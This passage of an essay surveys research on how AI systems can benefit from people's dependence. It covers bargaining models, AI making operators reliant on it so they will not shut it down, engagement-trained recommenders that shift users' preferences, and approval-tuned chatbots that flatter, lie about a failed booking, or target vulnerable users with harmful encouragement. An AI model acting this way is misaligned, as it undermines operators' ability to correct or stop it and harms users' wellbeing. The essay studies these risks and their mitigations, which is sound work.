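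The fourth answer is the most open to doubt, because an AI with modest goals might have no use for what people own. Such an AI would also have less to gain from their dependence.

In Mohseni's model, people who can still halt the development of more independent AI will also do so if they expect to be weaker later and get worse terms, even when both sides would have gained from continuing. The AI could prevent this by committing to give them a share later. A bakery is in much the same position when it won't buy an oven until the mill protects its fallback.

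If any of several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. Such an AI has already acquired options that protect it against any one group, so it can gain from others' dependence without having removed anyone's alternatives.

### How much care removes the incentive

Everything so far concerns agents that care only about their own payoff. Suppose instead that A puts a weight of a on B's payoff and 1 − a on its own, while the two still divide money by the same rule. Taking a pound off B's fallback moves p pounds from B to A. A values this at

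(1 − a)p − ap = p(1 − 2a)

The gain is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2a and disappears at a = 0.5, when A gives B's loss the same weight as its own gain. The husband in Anderberg and Rainer's model loses his motive for sabotage at the same point.

If agreement is certain, improving A's own fallback also only moves money from B to A, so its value shrinks by the same factor. Better service is different because it creates value for both sides. The table shows what a £10 change is worth to A, by its own weighted objective, when p = 0.8.

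| Weight on B's payoff | £10 off B's fallback | £10 added to A's fallback | £10 added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

With even a little care, A prefers better service to interference at the same cost, so interference has to be cheaper to compete.

Interference is even less attractive when the talks might fail, because if they do, B suffers the full loss and A gains nothing. With a 20 percent chance of failure and p = 0.8, the incentive to interfere disappears once a reaches about 0.43.

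The figure of one-half applies only when a pound is worth the same to both sides. In Mohseni's model, consider an AI that needs nobody and has all the bargaining weight. It leaves people at least as well off as before AI only if its weight on their well-being reaches

κ/(κ + u′)

where κ is what the AI gains from one more unit of resources, and u′ is what people gain from one more unit when they have just enough to be as well off as before. If the two are equal, the threshold is one-half. If the AI gains nine times as much, it is 0.9. An AI whose appetite for resources keeps growing relative to people's needs would have to care about almost nothing else.

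Mohseni also considers an AI that cares about a measure of people's well-being instead of the well-being itself. Suppose it puts half its weight on the measure, and the measure picks up only half of any change in well-being. Its effective weight on their well-being is then one-third, and in the bargaining formula, a third of the incentive to weaken them comes back. An AI whose makers believe it cares enough about its users could therefore still gain from their dependence, particularly if the measure misses what they lose by becoming dependent.

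These calculations assume that the rule for dividing the money stays the same. But an agent that cared about B might bargain less hard, which would reduce p and weaken the incentive further.

### Dependence as protection against shutdown

An operator deciding whether to switch a system off can compare the harm expected from keeping it running with the loss from stopping it. If the expected harm is 30 and the loss is 20, the operator stops the system. If the loss rises to 40 and the expected harm stays at 30, the operator keeps the system running, even though it is no safer.

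The loss from stopping is the operator's dependence on the system. Suppose the system's work is worth 60, and the operator could get work worth 40 from older software and trained staff. Stopping the system then costs 20. Three changes would each lead the operator to keep it:

| | Work with the system | Work without it | Expected harm | Decision | Operator ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 30 | Stop | 40 |
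| System becomes safer | 60 | 40 | 10 | Keep | 50 |
| System's work improves | 80 | 40 | 30 | Keep | 50 |
| Operator's fallback decays | 60 | 20 | 30 | Keep | 30 |

The operator always makes the best available choice. But when the fallback decays, the operator ends up with 30 instead of 40 and keeps a dangerous system because stopping it would be worse.

As with outside options, a change in the operator's loss from shutdown affects the decision only if it crosses a threshold. Raising the loss from 20 to 25 would not stop an operator who expects a harm of 30 from shutting the system down. But a system would rarely know what harm the operator expects. If the operator's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, each extra unit of loss lowers the chance of shutdown, and raising the loss from 20 to 40 cuts that chance from two-thirds to one-third.

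People other than the operator can add to the loss, as when users protest because a company is retiring a chatbot model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. In the example, these measures would keep the value of work without the system at 40. They cost money every year and may look wasteful until the operator needs them.

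*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats becoming indispensable as one of several ways an AI might reduce the chance that people override it. The AI could also do as they want, influence them, or get rid of them, and its preference depends on the drawbacks of each option. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing people, but Clark argues that it would not rule out becoming indispensable, because an AI can make an override less likely without harming anyone.

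Even where dependence harms the operators, care for people in general may be a weak safeguard. Suppose an AI's goal adds up the welfare of a million people, counted equally, and ten of them are operators who can switch it off. The operators' welfare makes up one part in 100,000 of the total. An AI could therefore give almost all its weight to human welfare and still give very little to the people it has reason to make dependent on it.

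### Which goals and planning horizons the argument needs

A system has a reason to protect itself only if it would lose something by being switched off. Clark argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, stopping early makes success less likely, which gives the system an incentive to avoid shutdown. This argument doesn't count possible goals, so it avoids Thorstad's objection to random goals. But Clark concedes that it doesn't predict what a system will do, because it leaves open how large the incentive is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that even if agents with many goals would avoid shutdown in many situations, they might not do so in those where their actions could be catastrophic. An argument about dependence requires situations in which the system can affect the operator's alternatives, but these needn't be catastrophic.

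The argument also assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. A system that is unsure what people want can learn from their decision to switch it off, so it has a reason to let them. If it made them dependent, it would learn less from their decisions, because an operator with no alternative might keep it running even when it wasn't doing what they wanted. A system that valued correction would therefore have a reason to keep the operator's fallback working.

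Clark also assumes that the system can rank all possible outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that lack preferences between some outcomes, and Clark accepts that the argument does not apply to them.

The planning horizon matters because protection against shutdown brings benefits only later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward at each step and faces a constant chance of shutdown. With a 1 percent chance per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI's expected future is worth about 50 steps' reward. If dependence halved the risk, that value would rise to about 67 steps' reward, so the AI would gain by giving up as much as 16 steps' reward to make others dependent on it. With a discount factor of 0.9, halving the risk is worth less than half of one step's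 reward. A system that cares only about finishing a ten-minute task has almost no reason to guard against its operator being able to replace it next year.

In the mill's case, a short planning horizon favored weakening the counterpart. But a short horizon discourages a system from making its operator dependent to avoid shutdown, because the system must spend effort now and benefits only if the operator would otherwise have stopped it later. A system with a short horizon might therefore exploit a customer's dependence while doing nothing to make itself harder to switch off. Similarly, Harris and Suo's AI gained from being able to trap the human only when it planned far enough ahead.

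None of these assumptions is necessary if operators choose which systems to keep. Suppose many systems each have an expected harm of 30, and some happen to be easier to replace than others. Operators will retire those whose loss would harm them by less than 30 and keep the rest. After a few rounds, most of the systems still running will be ones that people find hard to do without, even if no system planned to become indispensable.

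## How recommender systems trained on engagement can come to favour dependence

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or articles each user sees, are selected in much the same way as AI systems that operators can't easily replace. Companies train and test them on engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent or return visits. People use a service more when it improves, but also when they have fewer alternatives, and the measurements look the same in both cases.

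### What the system learns from

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a training loop that fits many systems. At each step, the system has a record of its recent recommendations and how the user responded to them. It makes a new recommendation, and a formula turns the user's response, such as a click or a like, into a number called the reward. Training then makes choices that led to high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning, the system learns to maximize the sum of rewards over many steps, with later rewards usually counting for less.

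The record shows what users did but not why. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. What users do next depends on interests that are missing from the record, and recommendations can change those interests. A recommendation can therefore affect the reward both through the user's immediate response and by changing how the user responds later.

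A recommendation also affects whether the user returns. Suppose item X brings engagement of 1.0 per visit and leaves an 80 percent chance that the user returns, while item Y brings 0.9 and leaves a 90 percent chance. If the system shows the same item each time, and a user who fails to return is gone for good, X leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 visits on average and Y to 10. Average total engagement is then 5 for X and 9 for Y. A system that maximizes engagement in the current visit alone picks X, and one with a long planning horizon picks Y. A horizon of four visits is enough to favour Y, by 3.10 to 2.95, while over three visits the two items are almost level.

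Y might keep more users because it is better or because it leaves them with less to do elsewhere. For example, suppose a user decides each evening whether to open an app. An evening on the app is worth 8 to them, and their best alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The table compares the effects of making the app worth 1 more and making every alternative worth 1 less.

| | Evenings on the app | Average value of an evening | Average value if the app vanished |
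|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 8.20 | 5.00 |
| App improves | 90% | 9.05 | 5.00 |
| Alternatives get worse | 90% | 8.05 | 4.00 |

Use of the app rises by the same amount after the improvement as after the decline. The system therefore gets the same reward, much as the mill earned the same from better deliveries as from interference. The user's dependence also rises from 3.20 to 4.05 in both cases, but the user is better off after the improvement and worse off after the decline.

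A recommender might leave a user with fewer good alternatives to it, even though it can't remove options such as the local cinema. Hours on the app can displace a hobby or a circle of friends, and the habit of using it can make evenings without it feel dull. A change of taste doesn't by itself make a user dependent. Someone who becomes a chess enthusiast through recommendations can follow chess in many other places, and may have better alternatives than before.

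### Short-sighted learners that behave as if they planned ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system trained only on the next click can still learn to favour actions that bring users back, even though its training objective should give it no reason to. They distinguished between an incentive that exists in a system's environment and one that its training method reveals. A system may behave for a long time as if an incentive were absent, until an apparently harmless change in training brings it out.

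Their simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating therefore earns more in the long run than never cooperating, but a learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. With ordinary training, the learners learned not to cooperate, as intended.

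Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. One common learning method sometimes failed even without an outer loop, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. This happened because it tended to cooperate several times in a row, and wrongly credited each new action with the payoff from the previous one.

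A company could create an outer loop without thinking of it as training, by trying several click-trained recommenders for a month and keeping the one with the most total use. Each recommender is learning to prefer items that get clicks, but the company will keep any version that happens to show items that increase total use.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users became more interested in any topic it showed them and used it more often if they liked its top article. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The faster change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, so the problem may not show up in weak learners.

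This simulation shows changes in users' preferences and in the audience, but it doesn't show dependence, because its users have no alternatives that could get better or worse. The recommender was scored on its accuracy, which it can raise by driving away users who are hard to predict, and driving users away is the opposite of making them dependent.

### Two simulations of changed preferences

In a paper first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommender systems designed to plan ahead. They drew the training loop as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the rewards. Designers want the system to use the path that runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded response and then to the reward. A second path runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden interests, and from there to later clicks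 and rewards. Because of this second path, the system may get more reward by changing what users want than by giving them what they already want.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make had recommendations not affected users' later preferences. Whether a system does this can therefore be tested, at least in a simulation.

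In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more partisan, an effect based loosely on studies of social media. The chance of a click can rise to at most 75 percent.

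The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tested what a left-wing user liked. For the next quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user had come to like much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already preferred.

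The polarizing strategy got about as much engagement as a crude policy that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, so training can produce a harmful strategy even when that strategy has no large advantage.

The simulated users can't leave and their alternatives stay the same, so here too only their preferences change. A newly partisan reader can find partisan articles almost anywhere, so the change doesn't make them dependent on the recommender. To represent dependence, the diagram would need a path from recommendations to the value of the user's alternatives, and from there to return visits and the reward.

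In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a company could foresee such changes before it released a recommender. They trained a model on records of past recommendations and choices, then used it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new system. They tested this on simulated users, since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. These users gradually adopted preferences that were likely to bring them more engagement, and some preferences made their choices more predictable.

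The table shows how much engagement different recommenders achieved. It also shows how much users would have valued the same items with their original preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
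| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those from random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted system changed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results show that it can happen but don't measure how often it does.

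They did not measure what users could get from other sources once their preferences had changed. If the new tastes were easy to satisfy elsewhere, users would be no more dependent than before, however much their preferences had changed. None of the three studies shows a recommender learning to make people's alternatives worse.

### What happened when people used social media less

Experiments with real users come closer to measuring dependence, but they provide less evidence of what caused it. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (*Digital addiction*, 2026). An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

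To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, about a fifth of the original reduction. The effect also works in reverse, so a recommender trained to maximize engagement over a long period can increase later use by increasing use today.

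To test for problems with self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89 percent of the group set them, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who expected to stick to their own plans would have no reason to pay for it.

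Using a model based on both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps an average of 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent.

The abstract of the original study, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), adds that people seem to pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. They are therefore less likely than a far-sighted bakery to foresee their own dependence.

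It is less clear that the participants had become dependent in the sense of having worse alternatives. Those paid to cut back reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. If earlier use had badly damaged people's alternatives, cutting back should have lowered their well-being. But participants only reduced their use, and for at most six weeks, so the experiment doesn't show what giving up the apps completely would have been like.

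Overuse also seems to explain only part of people's reliance on social media. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People would apparently lose a great deal without these services, even though many would like to use them less.

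### When nobody wants to be the only one to leave

Such estimates usually measure the compensation people would need to give up a service while everyone else stays on it. That is the right measure of their dependence, but it doesn't show whether the service improved their lives or made life without it worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues separated these two effects in 2023 experiments with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

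The researchers first found the smallest payment for which students who used TikTok or Instagram would deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then asked how small a payment students would accept if all other participants at their university had also been offered payment to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have everyone's account deactivated, including their own. They told the students that this would really happen if two-thirds of those at their university signed up.

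| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if the others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

On average, TikTok users would need to be paid $55 to leave by themselves, but would pay $24 for everyone at their university to leave. Staying on TikTok with everyone else was therefore $24 worse for them than nobody there using it, and leaving alone was $55 worse than staying. This made their fallback, leaving alone, $79 worse than it would have been if nobody at their university used TikTok. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. Not all users would pay for everyone to leave; 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would.

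These amounts reflect what students expected to feel, and they may have overestimated how left out they would be. Fear of missing out was the most common reason they gave for staying. Only about half of those who began the surveys joined the deactivation study, and these may have been the people most unhappy with the platforms. Participants also put the chance of the mass deactivation of Instagram at only about 45 percent, but those who thought it more likely viewed the platform even more negatively. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, where nobody minds being left out, users wanted to keep the apps for everyone, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results.

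People's fallback options got worse because others used the service, and the experiment did not vary what anyone's feed showed, so it is evidence about the network rather than the recommendation algorithm. Allcott and colleagues didn't isolate the algorithm either, because they varied how much people used the apps, including web browsers, which show whatever their users look up. To isolate the algorithm, researchers would have to give different recommenders to whole groups of friends for months, then take the service away from everyone and see which group coped worst. Independent researchers would need permission from the platforms, which rarely give it, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

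The network and the algorithm could also reinforce each other. A recommender that gets one student to open the app every day makes staying away slightly worse for that student's friends. If those friends then return more often, the system is rewarded for their visits too, and training will favor whatever kept the first student coming back. This could happen even if the system has no representation of friendship or loneliness, though the experiments do not show whether it happens.

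A company can also deliberately make it worse to go without its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that producers have an incentive to do this, and give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. The color makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone, which may sell iPhones without making them any better.

Allcott and colleagues report that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar allegations. But deliberately designing a platform to be addictive is different from training a recommender that ends up making it addictive. The ruling also covers the platforms' design in general, so it doesn't settle how much the recommender contributes.

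Allcott and colleagues also note, citing the European Commission's 2026 work, that curated feeds of short videos may be among the most engaging features of social media. These feeds have spread widely since the 2020 experiment, so its estimates may not describe today's platforms.

### When return visits are a good sign

Looking further ahead can also make the recommender better for its users, although the long-horizon system has looked like the dangerous one so far. For example, item X might be clickbait, which people click on and regret, while Y is an article good enough to bring them back.

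Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make this case by modelling a user with two minds. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, knowing how a visit usually goes. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, that side moves on to the next one before the reflective side can object. In the model, the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

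Each item is worth v to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and the time spent on it would be worth w elsewhere. After each item, its interest continues with probability s, so it lasts for 1/(1 − s) items on average. The impulsive side then keeps going with probability m after each item, which adds m/(1 − m) items that are worth nothing to the user and still cost w each. The user's net gain from a visit is

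(v − w)/(1 − s) − mw/(1 − m)

and the user stays away if this is negative. Suppose v is 1.5 and w is 1.

| Content | Items per visit | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts for 5 items, no impulsive viewing | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts for 6 items, no impulsive viewing | 6 | 3.0 |
| Interest lasts for 5 items, m = 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interest lasts for 5 items, m = 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Interest lasts for 5 items, m = 0.75 | 0 | user stays away |

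A visit can get one item longer because the content has become more interesting, which benefits the user, or merely because it has become harder to put down, which harms them. As the content becomes more compulsive, measured engagement keeps rising until the user suddenly quits. A platform that measured only the length of visits would get no warning, but one that counted return visits over a long period would have a reason to stop making content more compulsive well before the user quits.

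This defense of return visits is strongest when people decide deliberately whether to come back, but often they don't. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, over 70 percent of participants said they often or always check their phones as soon as they wake up. Even a careful decision to return shows only that the app is better than the alternative, which may have become worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues hold the value of the alternative, w, fixed, but their formula also shows what a platform would gain if w fell. While the user still has something to gain from a visit, its length doesn't depend on w. But a platform that makes its content as compulsive as users will tolerate can keep them for v/[(1 − s)w] items, which in the example is 7.5 when w is 1 and 10 when w falls to 0.75. As with outside options in bargaining, worse alternatives benefit the platform only if it has already pushed its users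 to the point of leaving.

### Training systems to look less far ahead

Designers can try to remove the incentive by training a recommender only on immediate responses. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system can't get anyone addicted in a single step, and that longer horizons give it more opportunities for manipulation. In the example with X and Y, a system trained only on immediate responses has no incentive to make people's alternatives worse so that they keep coming back.

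A short-sighted recommender also has no reason to keep users coming back by serving them better. If clickbait gets more clicks now than a good article that would bring users back later, it shows the clickbait, so shortening the horizon to reduce dependence makes the clickbait problem worse. A short horizon is also hard to guarantee, because an outer training loop can undo it. Even with a short horizon, the recommender in a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues changed users' preferences.

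Krueger and colleagues proposed blocking the outer loop with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives something up now for a later benefit, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Context swapping mostly worked in the simple tests, though with one combination of settings the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news service. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried it in the same simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, and found that users' preferences changed more slowly at first than without it, but eventually changed more.

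### Penalties and ignored paths

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues kept the long horizon but changed the objective. They rewarded the recommender for items that users would also have valued with their original preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. This penalized it for moving users' preferences far from either. With the penalty, the value of the recommended items by users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was lower than the short-sighted system achieved. A company that earns money from engagement would therefore lose revenue by adding the penalty.

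Outside a simulation, the penalty has to rely on a model of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender with such a model instead of the simulated users themselves, the penalty worked almost as well, but the model made the unpenalized system look less harmful than it was.

The penalty applies to preferences, so it would miss many forms of dependence. If a user's tastes stay the same while a hobby lapses and friends move their conversations to the app, the penalty is zero. Comparing the system with random recommendations doesn't help, because someone who spends every evening on an app with a random feed may also lose touch with friends. To penalize dependence, designers would have to estimate how well each user would manage without the service. They could get some evidence by paying a random sample of users to take a break, much as Allcott and colleagues paid people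 to cut back.

Farquhar and colleagues' method leaves the system able to affect users but removes its incentive to do so deliberately. In one of their examples, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shortest path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The modified agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it calculates no benefit from pushing and takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent will use the short path.

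The method evaluates each recommended item as if it had no effect on the user's preferences. In the news simulation, this slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But Farquhar and colleagues chose not to protect loyalty, the variable that determines how often people use the service, because they considered building loyalty through good service acceptable. A system trained this way could therefore still gain by making people's alternatives worse, if that brought them back more often.

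Protecting loyalty as well, by having the system treat the chance of a return visit as the same for both items, would go too far. The system would always pick X and would again have no reason to improve the service. A better objective would ignore only the return visits that happen because users' alternatives have got worse. Suppose Y's better quality would raise the chance of a return from 80 to 84 percent, and damage to users' alternatives accounts for the rest of the rise to 90. Under this objective, Y would be worth 0.9/0.16, or about 5.6, and the system would still prefer it to X. If quality accounted for only one percentage point of the rise, Y would be worth about 4.7, and the system would choose X.

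It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from each cause. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't measure such effects more than one step ahead, so designers would need a trustworthy simulation or further assumptions. The harm can also still happen after the incentive is removed. In the simulation, people's interests changed somewhat even under completely random recommendations, and they changed more under an accurate recommender, just because it often showed people what they liked. A service that people use only because it is good may crowd out their other activities in the same way.

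### Asking users what they want

All these methods need someone to decide which changes in a user are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the user should decide. People have preferences about their own preferences. A recommender that followed clicks would fail someone who enjoys a certain kind of film but wishes they didn't, and one that prevented every change would fail someone who dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell users how a recommendation might change them and ask for their consent, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers.

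They concede that a system might then learn to change what people want to want. Consent also requires the system to predict its effects on a particular person, which is much harder than rating a film.

The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are a simpler way to act on users' wishes, and participants kept using them for all twelve weeks. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, less than half of the 48 minutes that the researchers attribute to self-control problems. The effect might be smaller in an ordinary app, because the researchers guided participants in choosing limits that matched how much they wanted to use each app. A platform that trains its recommender on engagement would also have little reason to make such limits easy to find. Allcott and colleagues discuss requiring apps to include time limits, as well as setting age limits and restricting addictive features.

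Limits help someone who wants to use an app less and can do so alone, but they don't help the students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok yet would each need to be paid $55 to leave first. If a recommender asked each of these students separately whether they wanted to keep using TikTok, they could truthfully say yes.

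## How chatbots tuned on user approval can foster reliance

Companies can train a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that individual users give its replies. These ratings look like a better guide than clicks, because users have to judge a reply rather than just keep looking at it. But they usually judge it soon after reading it, when they can't yet know whether it has left them less able to manage without the chatbot.

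### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. That alone doesn't make it a good assistant, so developers train it further on people's reactions to its replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method. Developers collect people's judgments of replies and train a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgments. The preference model then scores the chatbot's new replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers now use other training data too, but human feedback remains central.

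Companies can also tune chatbots without asking users for ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, a companion app, trained a scoring model on its users' behavior. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. If that number is three, all but the last three replies in a conversation count as engaging. A reply that solves the user's problem and lets them close the app therefore counts as a failure, while one that keeps them talking by making them feel guilty about leaving can count as a success.

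Chai's chatbot wrote several candidate replies for each turn, and the app showed the user the one that a scoring model ranked highest. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and in a month-long test of new users, over 30 percent more kept coming back. Selecting among replies had these effects without any change to the chatbot itself. To see how strong this selection can be, suppose each candidate has a one in ten chance of playing on the user's guilt, and the scoring model always ranks such replies highest. The user would then get a guilt-inducing reply 34 percent of the time with four candidates and 97 percent of the time with 32.

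The experiment on Chai's users shows that a company can have an incentive to keep people talking and can act on it with little effort. The longer conversations don't prove dependence, since the users may have enjoyed the stories more.

A user's rating covers one conversation, so it rewards reliance only when whatever makes people rely on the chatbot also pleases them right away. Return visits reward reliance directly, and they can influence a chatbot even if the company trains it only on ratings. If the company keeps whichever version brings the most users back, it adds an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. That loop can select for reliance even if no one asked for it.

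### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its only reward is the user's approval. They took a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each round of training made approved replies more likely.

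In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the model as a therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. When these users approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage those urges.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and give them the harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

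The simulated users in this experiment were already dependent, so it does not show that the chatbot made them dependent. It shows a behavior that training on approval can teach, but the simulated users had no friends or therapists, so it cannot show whether real users would lose theirs. The experiment also suggests that average satisfaction is a poor safeguard, because a model can treat 98 users in 100 well and exploit the other two.

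Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding safety training improved the model's test scores but left much of its harmful behavior in place.

OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

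### Flattery and the wish to come back

Flattery pleases people at once, and any harm usually comes later. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users and what effects this has. The 11 models they tested, some since replaced, endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. In a set of disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

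The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Compared with the disapproving version, the endorsing one left people 25 percent more convinced they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

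A company that trains on ratings or return visits thus has an incentive to let its chatbot flatter. The size of that incentive is less certain, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. Some of the 13 percent may come from people avoiding a chatbot that had just criticized them. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they intended to do, not whether they came back.

The effect on apologies can leave people with fewer alternatives to the chatbot, because someone who falls out with a friend and doesn't make up has one person fewer to ask for advice. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow the friendships, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In one of its five studies, people talked to a flattering chatbot over three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal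 advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Most people who could choose among styles of reply preferred flattery, because it made them feel understood rather than because the advice was better.

This is some of the most direct evidence from chatbot studies of a fallback getting worse. The friends presumably hadn't changed in three weeks, but people found them less satisfying by comparison. Still, this measures how people felt about their alternatives, and the feeling might fade once they stopped using the chatbot.

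### How users rate conversations that may harm them

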